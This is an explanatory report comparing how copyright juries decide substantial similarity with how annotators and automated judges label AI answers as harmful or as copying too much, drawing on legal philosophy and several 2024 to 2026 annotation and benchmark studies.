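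Majority voting can amplify the effect of knowing who wrote an answer. Suppose 45% of people would call an answer harmful if they thought a person wrote it, and 55% would if they thought an AI did. A panel of five who think an AI wrote it would label the answer harmful about 59% of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so about 84% of the time. The larger panel is more consistent, but its verdict depends more on who the panelists think wrote the answer.

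The damage this does depends on how evaluators use the scores. If annotators add the same amount to every AI system's harm ratings, the systems' ranking stays the same. But a comparison between an AI and a human professional would be unfair to the AI, and a system might exceed a fixed limit on harmful answers that it would otherwise have met. The shift may also vary. In Balganesh and colleagues' first study, it ranged from almost nothing to 0.69 points, depending on the images.

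Evidence from outside the law suggests the problem isn't confined to copyright. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business that nothing they tried reliably reduced the effect, including presenting the AI as more human. But rating a story lower is different from judging it harmful. Annotators might even be more lenient towards a machine that insults someone, because they don't think it meant to. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023, and Avery thinks reactions could reverse as people get used to AI.

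Evaluators can measure the effect for their own task with the same kind of experiment. They would randomly divide annotators into three groups and give everyone the same answers and instructions. One group would be told that an AI wrote the answers, another that a person did, and the third nothing about the author. The third group would help show whether attributing the answers to an AI raises harm ratings or attributing them to a person lowers them, though some of its members will guess that an AI was involved. With one rating per person, about 100 people in each group would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as Avery and Schuster's.

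## Whether a verdict reports a fact or creates one

An experimenter can show that an irrelevant fact changed people's verdicts without knowing which verdict was correct, or even whether there was a correct one.

Suppose two juries hear the same copyright case in separate courtrooms. They listen to the same two songs, hear the same witnesses and get the same accurate instructions. One jury finds the songs substantially similar and the other does not. There are at least three ways to understand the disagreement:

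- On the error view, one jury is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.
- On the latitude view, neither jury is wrong, because the standard permits either verdict in a case like this.
- On the creation view, the question had no answer until a jury gave one.

The latitude and creation views both excuse the juries, but for different reasons. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *No Right Answer?* (1978), illustrates the difference with contracts. A legal system could class some contracts, such as those signed by people aged 16 to 20, as "inchoate" and give judges permission to enforce them or not. Alternatively, the law might contain nothing that bears on a contract, not even that permission, and the judge would have to decide without legal guidance.

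Something similar to the case of the two juries happened in *Arnstein v. Porter*. Balganesh's *The Questionable Origins of the Copyright Infringement Analysis* (2016) recounts how three appeal judges listened to recordings of the songs. Jerome Frank and Learned Hand heard similarities that Charles Clark could not find, even after playing the records repeatedly.

### The argument that there is nothing to be right about

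The creation view has a simple argument behind it:

1. Whether two songs are substantially similar depends on how ordinary observers respond to them.
2. Ordinary observers respond differently to the same songs.
3. When their responses differ, nothing else makes one verdict correct.
4. So in a contested case, a jury has nothing to be right or wrong about.

Philosophers call a standard response-dependent if whether something meets it depends on how certain people respond. The copyright standard of substantial similarity is at least partly response-dependent. *Copyright and the Brain* (Bartholomew, 2020) notes that courts also call the ordinary-observer standard the "audience test" and focus on viewers' spontaneous reactions. It quotes *Nash v. CBS* (1990), in which a federal appeals court doubted that there is "an" answer to the question of how to compare two works. The court was doubting that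 one method could cover every case, and particular cases can have clear answers without a general method.

Response-dependence doesn't rule out mistakes. Whether a berry is poisonous to humans depends on how human bodies react to it, but a hiker who thinks a deadly berry is safe is still wrong.

### Counting the observers

Listeners disagree, as the study of forty music disputes found. But the proportion who respond in a given way is a fact, even if no one has measured it. Suppose 60% of ordinary listeners would say that one song takes too much from another, and the law treats a majority as enough. Then the songs are substantially similar, and a jury that finds otherwise is wrong.

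Careful juries would still often disagree. If each has 12 jurors picked at random, about 16% of juries would start with a majority for "no", and another 18% would start evenly split. Two juries would start with majorities on opposite sides about 21% of the time. Their disagreement would come from random sampling, so it would not be evidence that the question lacked an answer.

But the law doesn't say that a majority is enough. If the threshold were two-thirds, the same 60% would mean the songs were not substantially similar. The law also doesn't fully settle whose responses count, and Bartholomew cites brain research suggesting that reactions vary with the audience and the kind of work. If half of all listeners are fans of the genre, the 60% might be an average of 75% among fans and 45% among everyone else. Bartholomew wants courts to admit surveys so that juries can see this variation, but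 accepts that where to draw the line is a policy question. A survey could therefore establish the verdict share without settling which verdict is correct.

The survey question would also need to be about a response that people can have without knowing the legal answer. If the question is whether the songs are substantially similar in law, and the law defines substantial similarity as whatever such people say, respondents have no basis for an answer. *Arnstein* suggests a suitable response, because it refers to what pleases the ears of lay listeners.

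### An idealized observer

So far this report has treated the ordinary observer as a real person or a statistical summary of real people, but courts don't always do so. Bartholomew quotes the legal scholar Alfred Yen, who observed that courts generally refuse evidence of how actual people judged two works, because those judgments may not be appropriate for copyright law.

The observer might instead be an idealized listener who pays full attention to both songs and ignores everything irrelevant, such as how long the songwriter worked. Real listeners would then be mistaken if they judged a copier more harshly because the original took months to make, no matter how many of them did so.

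Idealizing the observer removes disagreement that comes from inattention or prejudice. Other disagreement may remain, since two attentive and fair-minded listeners could still differ over whether melody matters more than rhythm. There is also a limit to how far we can idealize, because a listener who notices every borrowed chord is no longer ordinary and might find infringement where the song's audience would hear nothing familiar.

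Part of the infringement question doesn't depend on how listeners respond. Copyright doesn't protect a standard blues chord progression, so a jury that finds infringement because two songs share only that progression has made a legal mistake, even if every listener hears the resemblance. Some questions about what copyright protects are hard, but lawyers can support their answers with statutes, precedents and reasons, and some answers are better than others.

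### Fact or norm

Frank's opinion in *Arnstein* treated both parts of an infringement claim as questions of fact. Balganesh agrees about actual copying, which concerns a past event, but considers whether Porter took too much to be a normative judgment about what is acceptable. Balganesh argues that Frank called it a question of fact so that a jury would decide it.

The judges' private papers support this account. The trial judge had rejected Arnstein's story as "fantastic" and ended the case without a trial. Frank thought the songs were somewhat similar and wanted a jury to hear the claim, despite being an outspoken critic of juries. Five days later, he was willing to decide another infringement dispute without a jury. Courts have since abandoned *Arnstein*'s rule about when a judge may end a case before trial, but they have kept the principle that jurors should decide how much copying is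 too much.

The label "question of fact" is therefore weak evidence that a verdict reports a fact. But a normative question can have a right answer too. Slavery is unjust, and Dworkin suggests this could be true regardless of what anyone thinks. If improper appropriation is a normative question, we should expect adjudicators to defend their answers with reasons, but juries don't give any. Balganesh complains that leaving the question to juries has kept courts from developing principles that might help answer it.

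### Hart's scorer

Appeals seem to count against the creation view, because a judge who overturns a verdict treats it as a mistake. But appeal judges often ask only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. They assume that some verdicts are unreasonable, which the latitude view also holds. When judges refuse to second-guess a jury's overall impression, as they did in the tattoo case, they come close to treating whatever the jury decides as correct.

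Even where judges do review verdicts, appeals have to end somewhere. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates what follows with a game whose players first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts because the ruling is final, but the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer has misapplied it.

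Hart contrasts this with a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can't make a mistake. In the ordinary game, a player who announces the score is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without the scorer's authority. In scorer's discretion, the player can only be predicting what the scorer will say.

If every verdict created a fact rather than reporting one, copyright infringement would be whatever the jury decided it was. That is hard to believe in clear cases. A jury that found infringement between two songs with no melody, words or rhythm in common would be wrong, even though its verdict would bind the parties until a judge overturned it.

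But Hart thinks rules leave some cases open. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may be unclear whether it covers roller skates. Whoever applies the ban has to decide whether skates resemble the clear cases "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. The decision need not be arbitrary, but it "is in effect a choice". According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart had argued in 1956 that such discretion is reasoned and constrained, and lies between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule.

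Hart's account supports the error view for clear cases and something like the latitude view for borderline ones. Copyright probably has many borderline cases, because sufficient resemblance is the whole question there, not just a problem at the edges of a rule. Hart also thinks that if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players put up with it, they are no longer playing cricket. Very noisy verdicts could likewise be a sign that juries no longer share a standard.

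### Dworkin's right answers

Dworkin defends a much bolder form of the error view. In his example, a statute invalidates "sacrilegious contracts", and Tom and Tim have signed a contract on a Sunday. Lawyers disagree about whether the contract is sacrilegious, and learning more about what the legislators had in mind wouldn't settle the question.

This disagreement implies that there is no answer only if we accept what Dworkin calls the demonstrability thesis: a claim can't be true if nobody can prove it once all the facts about the physical world and about people's behaviour and thoughts are known. Dworkin replies that the thesis holds only if there are no other kinds of facts.

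Dworkin imagines scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person, to show how people can have good reasons for a claim they can't prove. Under strict rules, the scholars may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, so many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote. Most of the interesting questions then have an answer, and the scholars can give reasons for their answers even when they can't prove them. A few questions still have no answer. For example, the scholars should refuse to say whether David had type A blood, because nothing in the novel makes one blood type more likely than another.

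Dworkin thinks that law resembles the version with looser rules. In his view, a legal claim is true if it follows from the best justification of the settled law, and ties should be extremely rare in a system with as much settled law as the United States or Britain has. One of the two juries would then almost certainly be wrong. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, thinks the logic of moral argument makes it obvious that moral claims can be true or mistaken. People do argue as if they can be, but that assumption could be wrong.

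This reasoning works better for some parts of a copyright dispute than for others. Courts have written thousands of opinions on substantial similarity, many of them about what copyright protects, so there is plenty of settled law for a claim about filtering to fit. There is much less for a juror's impression of a song's overall feel. Jury verdicts come without reasons and don't bind later juries, so even a large number of them may be little more help than the novel is in determining David's blood type. Dworkin would add that when precedents don't settle a case, political morality can still favour one side. That might mean asking which verdict better serves the purposes of copyright, such as protecting a songwriter's market. But it is hard to see how those purposes would distinguish a song that takes 30% of a melody from one that takes 35%.

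A default rule could supply an answer where the standard doesn't. Dworkin points out that a legal system could treat every claim that isn't true as false, so that a borderline "sacrilegious" contract would count as valid. Plaintiffs have to prove substantial similarity, so one could similarly argue that defendants should win whenever the standard doesn't settle the case, which would make the jury that found infringement the mistaken one. But burdens of proof normally deal with gaps in the evidence, and it isn't obvious that they extend to gaps in the standard.

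### Fair procedures without a right answer

A verdict might deserve respect because of how the jury reached it, even if there was no right answer to find. Rawls (1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice*. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that guarantees it. For example, someone who has to cut a cake and take the last piece will cut equal slices. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no sure way to meet it. In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a fair trial can still convict an innocent person.

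Pure procedural justice has no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair.

The error view treats a copyright trial as imperfect procedural justice, while the creation view can treat it as pure procedural justice. The latitude view combines the two, because an independent standard rules out some verdicts and the jury's choice decides among the rest.

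Rawls stresses that pure procedural justice requires people to actually carry out the procedure. Nobody can claim money by showing that they could have won it in fair bets. Similarly, a defendant wouldn't be liable just because a jury would probably have found infringement.

The comparison with gambling is imperfect, though. Gamblers choose to play, but songwriters can be sued without their consent. And if a verdict had no standard to meet, a coin toss would be as fair as a trial and far cheaper. Litigants would surely object to a coin toss, because they expect the verdict to depend on the songs.

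### What each view makes an evaluation measure

The same three views apply when annotators disagree about whether an AI system's answer is demeaning or whether a song it wrote is too similar to an older one.

On the error view, human labels are fallible evidence of the correct verdict, so a model can be right when most annotators are wrong. A good score means that the model is close to the truth. Scoring methods that assume a hidden true label rely on this view.

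On the creation view, no correct label exists until the adjudicators decide, so a model can only predict their decision, as players in a game of scorer's discretion can only predict the scorer's ruling. A model judge that evaluators have appointed to settle the label is an exception, because it has no one else's verdict to predict. Evaluators can still check whether it follows the procedure they set.

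On the latitude view, either verdict is acceptable in a contested case, so evaluators can't mark either one as a mistake. They can check whether the model stayed within the permitted range and followed the procedure, for instance by setting aside stock elements and ignoring irrelevant facts. Evaluators may need different views for different items, since even a test set of mostly contested cases will usually contain some clear ones.

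The same model can rank differently on each measure. Suppose three models judge 100 song disputes, and we know the correct verdict in each. Juries get 80 right. In the other 20, they find infringement even though the songs share only stock elements.

Model A is right about all 20 of the stock-element disputes and 70 of the other 80. Model B imitates juries, so it is wrong about all 20 but right about 76 of the other 80. Model C is right about 14 of the 20 and 58 of the other 80. To test one part of the procedure, evaluators rerun every dispute after changing how long the first songwriter worked, and count the verdicts that stay the same.

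| Model | Correct verdicts | Verdicts that match the jury's | Verdicts unchanged by the irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| B | 76 | 96 | 60 |
| C | 72 | 64 | 98 |

Model B ranks second for truth, first for prediction and last for procedure. A songwriter who wants to know the risk of losing in court should consult B. Hart accepts that when a rule doesn't settle a case, a guarded prediction of what the courts will do is often the most useful thing to offer. A judge who wants help spotting juries' mistakes would do better with A. Model C is the least affected by the irrelevant fact, but it gets the most verdicts wrong, perhaps because its threshold for similarity is too high or too low.

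Outside an invented example, evaluators could fill in only the last two columns of the table, because they have no list of correct verdicts.

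## How far people disagree about harmful AI answers

Without such a list, evaluators rely on annotators' labels. Four studies from 2026 measured how closely such labels match someone else's judgment of the same item.

### Four measurements

A blind user asks a chatbot how to cook an egg, and the chatbot suggests touching the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) looked for harms of this kind by giving 175 prompts about disability to three AI models, which produced 525 answers. Two annotators, from a group of four who all had experience of disability, labelled each answer harmful or safe.

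Agreement between annotators (kappa) averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. They disagreed about 143 answers (27.2%). A fifth rater settled every dispute alone, calling 57 answers harmful and 86 safe. The harm rate was 17.5% among the undisputed answers and 23.6% among all answers. Depending on the fifth rater's votes, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 12.8% to 40%. The three models ranked the same with and without the disputed answers.

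For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety filters. The students judged what users had asked for, not what an AI answered. To find hard prompts, the researchers trained three classifiers on part of the dataset and kept the prompts that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful.

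The students' labels differed from the original labels on 27.5% of the 1,275 prompts. About 15.2% of the prompts changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe, so the overall harm rate rose by only about three percentage points. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, the students' kappa with each other was 0.55. Students could flag a prompt as nonsensical or too ambiguous, and the researchers removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for that reason. Kappa might have been lower if the students had been required to label every prompt.

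Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, asked two annotators whether each of 1,050 AI answers complied with a malicious request. The first annotator marked 161 answers as harmful and the second marked 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.66. Those figures imply this breakdown:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: safe |
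|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| First annotator: safe | 10 | 879 |

The two annotators disagreed about 78 answers. If they had ranked the answers identically from least to most harmful and differed only in where they drew the line, they would have disagreed about 161 − 103 = 58, all in the same direction. A difference in threshold could therefore account for most of the disagreements, but not the other 20. If both annotators had made random mistakes at the same rate, the disagreements would have split about evenly instead of 68 to 10. But carelessness can also produce a lopsided split, because someone who skims a long answer is more likely to miss harm than to imagine it.

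The choice of annotator matters because Mishra and colleagues used a model judge to label their full set of 41,944 answers. The judge marked 163 of the 1,050 sampled answers as harmful and agreed with the first annotator more often than the second annotator did. Researchers using the second annotator's threshold would have found 37% fewer harmful answers in this sample than the judge did.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests safety filters in 13 language settings, using rules drawn from documents such as the EU's AI Act. Five AI models labelled each item, and the researchers kept only the items that at least four labelled the same way. They then checked a sample for each language by having ten human annotators judge whether each of 80 items broke a stated rule.

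Individual annotators matched the label 81.6% of the time across AI answers and three kinds of user request. On the answers alone, which the researchers had designed to be borderline, they matched it 72.6% of the time. A majority of the ten annotators matched the label on 82.7% of the 260 answers. On the other 45 or so, the majority contradicted the label or the vote was tied, even though at least four of the five models had agreed.

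### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Study | What people judged | Labels compared | Selection of items | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | AI answers about disability | One annotator's with another's | Prompts written to bring out 12 kinds of harm | 27.2% |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Users' prompts | Students' with the original dataset's | Only prompts that classifiers found uncertain | 27.5% |
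| Mishra and colleagues | Whether AI answers complied with malicious requests | One annotator's with another's | 150 answers from each of seven models | 7.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether requests and answers broke a stated rule | Individual people's with those of five AI models | Only items on which at least four models agreed | 18.4% |

The first two percentages are almost identical, but one measures how often two people disagreed about an answer, and the other measures how often new labels for a prompt differed from old ones. A harmful prompt can easily get a harmless answer, such as a refusal. In the full set that Mishra and colleagues labelled, the label for the prompt matched the label for the answer 50.46% of the time, a kappa of 0.06. Part of the mismatch arose because some prompt labels recorded attempts to manipulate the model rather than requests for something harmful.

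Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on how common harm is in the sample. Mishra and colleagues' model judge found harm in about 16% of the 1,050 answers but only 3.66% of the full set, so the same two annotators could have a different kappa on a more typical sample.

The selection of hard items may affect measured agreement most. Ferrao and colleagues kept the prompts that their classifiers were unsure about, while Zhao and colleagues threw out the items that their models disagreed about. Annotators who agree on 98% of clear items and 70% of borderline ones would agree on about 95% of a dataset where a tenth of the items are borderline. They would be just as consistent on a dataset where four-fifths are borderline, but their overall agreement would be about 76%.

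To find out which dataset has the most reliable labels, researchers would have to give the same annotators random samples from every dataset and ask them the same question about each sample.

### Slips, vague instructions and values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task or do it badly. The instructions may be vague. A ban on "offensive language", for example, doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it. Annotators may also hold different values, and so disagree about what counts as harm even when they read the instructions the same way.

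A majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement alike, but each needs a different response. Better training can reduce mistakes, and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity, but someone has to decide what to do about differences in values.

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead work out each annotator's rules from the labels:

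1. An AI model reads a safety dataset and lists the safety-related concepts in it, such as ammunition. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483.
2. Software records which concepts appear in each text, without judging whether they are harmful.
3. An algorithm looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one annotator's labels. A rule might be that an answer is unsafe if it mentions a weapon and the model complies with the request. If no rule applies, the answer counts as safe.
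4. The researchers compare the rules for different annotators.

They first tried this on AI models acting as annotators. When they told one model to treat weapons as safe and, separately, to treat drugs as safe, the two sets of rules differed in the expected way. But the rules only partly capture how an annotator decides. For one model, the rules reproduced 73% of its labels but caught only 47% of the answers it had labeled unsafe.

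These tests used BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of prompts and AI answers with safety labels. Five models labelled the answers about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of them. Models don't get tired, so fatigue can't explain the conflicts, although the weaker models may have misread some answers. Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if new human annotators relabelled BeaverTails. That is a rough guess, because it applies the disagreement rate for AI models on one topic to people on every topic.

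The human annotations come from the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It contains 350 conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A group of 123 people in the United States rated every conversation, and safety experts supplied a reference label for each.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for rules that individual raters seemed to follow but the experts didn't. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers attributed the first pattern to a misunderstanding and the other two to vague instructions.

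Some of the misunderstandings may simply be the result of poor work by raters. Oesterling and colleagues used all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged and excluded from their own analysis for problems such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

Vague instructions and differences in values are also hard to separate. A rater who objects when a chatbot changes the subject after a racist remark may have found the instructions unclear, or may believe that letting the remark pass condones it. Rewriting the instructions would mean taking a side on whether it does. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurry and that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

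Kim and colleagues are more confident about why their annotators disagreed. The annotators agreed relatively well about physical harm but hardly at all about whether an answer was pitying (kappa 0.09) or ignored someone's disability (0.18). Since all the annotators used the same guidelines, Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to contested norms rather than vague wording. But the guidelines could have been clearer about physical harm than about pity. The two low kappas are also based on only about 30 answers each.

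### What an annotator's background changes

Aroyo and colleagues designed their dataset to study differences between groups, so they recruited raters across several age and ethnic groups and had each of them rate every conversation. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare younger and older people, for example.

After 19 poor raters were removed, the majority label from the remaining 104 differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts chose "unsafe" in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. The experts, whose work included writing rating guidelines, therefore had a much lower threshold for harm than the public. Agreement also varied between ethnic groups, and some demographic traits mattered more than others.

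Oesterling and colleagues found some differences between age groups in the same data. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by ice. The chatbot responded warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Later studies suggest that such differences are real but explain only a small part of the disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Yet women disagreed among themselves about toxicity as much as men did (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.38 within each group). The researchers also report disagreement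 in 85.3% of cases, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale, even between a 4 and a 5.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as a threat to children, explained 27.3%.

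Ratings differ between countries as well as between individuals. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries by how their residents answered an international survey of values. On average, demographics and cultural group each explained about 5% of the variation between raters. These percentages aren't comparable with Li and colleagues', which are shares of all the variation in ratings, including the variation between prompts.

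Saakyan and colleagues nevertheless estimate that evaluators who ignored culture would wrongly label about 10% of items safe. People from one part of the cultural map consider these items unsafe. A small average difference can have this effect by flipping the majority on closely divided items.

Groups can rate harm differently because of what they know as well as what they value. In the disability study, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to the kinds of prompt closest to their own disability. They may have cared more about those harms or known more about them. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that a long list of outdoor dangers could make the condition worse, while another annotator sees a helpful answer. The fifth rater had no personal experience of disability and flagged fewer of the subtle harms. Some of the 86 disputed answers that this rater called safe may therefore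 be harmful in ways that only one of the original annotators knew enough to spot.

### Annotators compared with juries

Copyright jurors and safety annotators both apply vague standards, because no rule defines how much copying is "substantial" or how much pity makes an answer harmful.

People's thresholds vary in both settings. The listeners in the study of forty music disputes were less inclined than the courts to find infringement. In the disability study, annotators' median harm ratings for prompts ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). They agreed less about individual prompts, where averaging over a category did not hide their differences.

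Hard cases are overrepresented in both fields, because clear copyright disputes tend to settle and safety researchers often look for borderline items on purpose.

But the procedures are very different. Jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for both sides, often for days. Ferrao and colleagues' students spent a median of 57 seconds on each label, and nobody argued for either answer. One prompt asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back, which the dataset gives as an example of a completely harmful request. An advocate for the user might have pointed out that friends tease each other. Hearing arguments might not make annotators agree more, though, since the experts in the "Blurred Lines" trial contradicted each other on nearly everything.

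Jurors also deliberate and normally have to agree on a verdict, whereas the students couldn't see each other's labels. Annotation is therefore much better than jury verdicts for measuring noise. The pilot study of 17 music disputes is the closest copyright equivalent, because its listeners also judged alone and heard no arguments. Their kappa was about 0.06, well below the 0.31 in the disability study. But the listeners judged only disputes serious enough to produce a legal claim, whereas many of the chatbot answers were plainly safe.

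A jury's verdict decides whether one person owes another money, and the loser can appeal. A safety label isn't binding, so annotators have less reason to agonise over it. But it can affect more people than a verdict, because developers may use it to train a filter that screens millions of requests. The people whose requests the filter blocks usually cannot challenge the original label.

Relabelling a dataset is the closest equivalent to appealing the original judgments. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on their students' labels instead of the originals, its F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms, rose from 0.800 to 0.811 on held-out data. This suggests the new labels were slightly better overall, but the test's answer key was also a set of labels and could contain errors too.

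## Testing whether an AI system's output copies too much

Annotators who label AI answers as harmful or safe usually follow guidelines that researchers wrote. But the standard for whether an AI system's story or song copies too much comes from copyright law, so evaluations inherit the courts' difficulty in deciding how much is too much. Developers can't put every output before a jury, so researchers have replaced the legal question with tests that software can run.

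### Counting copied words

Verbatim copying is the easiest kind to measure. An evaluator chooses a minimum length, such as 50 words in a row, and a program counts the passages in the outputs that are at least that long and also appear in the protected work. Anyone who repeats the search on the same texts will get the same count.

The number of copied outputs an evaluator finds depends heavily on which outputs the evaluator searches, as the lawsuits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft show. In the publishers' cases, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. In the authors' case, at most seven in ten million ChatGPT conversations (0.00007%) reproduced text from the authors' books, typically a few dozen words, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of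 Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The authors' expert pulled 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). Logs from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, showed no such passages for 202 titles. Each side has an interest in its own figures, but both could be right, because the logs show what ordinary users received and someone who sets out to extract a book's text may get far more of it.

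If an evaluator checks 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no copying, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 in every million.

A count also doesn't settle whether the copying is unlawful. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) point out in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* that the telephone directory in *Feist* contained 1,309 listings identical to its rival's. The directory's publisher still won because the listings were facts. A novelist who retells another writer's plot may infringe copyright without repeating a sentence.

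### Scoring events and characters

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) built *COPYBENCH*, a benchmark that uses copyrighted novels to measure both kinds of copying. To test for verbatim copying, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 books, asked it to continue, and compared the result with the book's next 50 words. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. When the two texts are the same length, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of either text.

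Suppose the original sentence is "The old clock struck nine as she opened the door":

| Output | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The old clock struck ten as she closed the door | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| At nine by the ancient timepiece, she unlocked the door | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |

The second output scores lower although its meaning is closer to the original. Chen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.8 as copying, so neither output would qualify.

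The test for copied plot and characters used 118 novels that have a CliffsNotes study guide. An AI model extracted about 20 important events from the guide's summary of each book. The tested model then wrote an original story from an opening based on one of those events. A second AI model checked which of the events appeared in the story, and a program searched for names of the book's characters that were not already in the opening. A story counted as copying if it shared more than five events or more than three characters with the book.

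| Model | Verbatim copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama3-70B with a verbatim filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

These models are long out of date, but the filter's effect is still instructive. The filter stops a model from producing a word that would complete a copied phrase. It nearly eliminated verbatim copying but barely changed the other two rates, so a developer who tracked only verbatim copying would have thought the problem was solved.

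To check the automatic scores, Chen and colleagues asked annotators which events and characters appeared in some of the stories. The software's decisions matched the annotators' 89% of the time for events and 96% of the time for characters. But the annotators confirmed only 68% of the events that the software had detected. At that rate, a story flagged for six shared events would contain about four of them.

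The annotators also answered a much easier question than a jury does. They judged whether an event was present, not whether a story took too much. The researchers chose the thresholds of five events and three characters themselves. A model could pass the character test by renaming everyone. A story full of stock events could fail the event test without taking anything protected. The study guides would get the highest score for event copying, because the lists of events came from them. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to draw legal conclusions from the results.

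### Ten evaluators for EU law

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) try to get closer to the legal question with PSALM, a set of ten automated evaluators based on EU copyright law. Six of them measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. The other four check whether the similarity might be lawful because it is parody, pastiche, quotation or the use of stock elements.

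Each evaluator uses GPT-5-nano as a judge. For characters, for example, the judge compares their traits, development, relationships, background, behaviour and role in the story. Traits, development and relationships count most, and role counts least because so many stories have a mentor or a villain. The judge then combines the comparisons into one of five scores: 0 (clearly different), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 (identical or nearly so).

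Scharrenberg and Sun tested the evaluators on 50 pairs of texts they had designed themselves. Each evaluator had five pairs, one for each score, and judged every pair five times. About 95% of the scores matched the intended ones, and the average error was 0.037. The worst mistakes all came from the evaluators for characters and pastiche. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that PSALM is better at detecting very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases, where a court's view is hardest to predict.

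Scharrenberg and Sun also decided which scores were correct, so the test shows only that the model judge applies their criteria consistently. The scores contain little noise, but their bias relative to a court's decisions is unknown because the researchers had no labels from lawyers or courts to compare them with. They accept this, calling the results evidence of "measurement stability, not of legal validity".

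They also chose the weights themselves, and point out that a strong answer on one question can offset a weak answer on another. The law doesn't always allow that. Under EU law, a parody must evoke the original and also differ noticeably from it. A very funny text that hardly differs from the original would fail that requirement, yet PSALM might still give it a middling score for parody.

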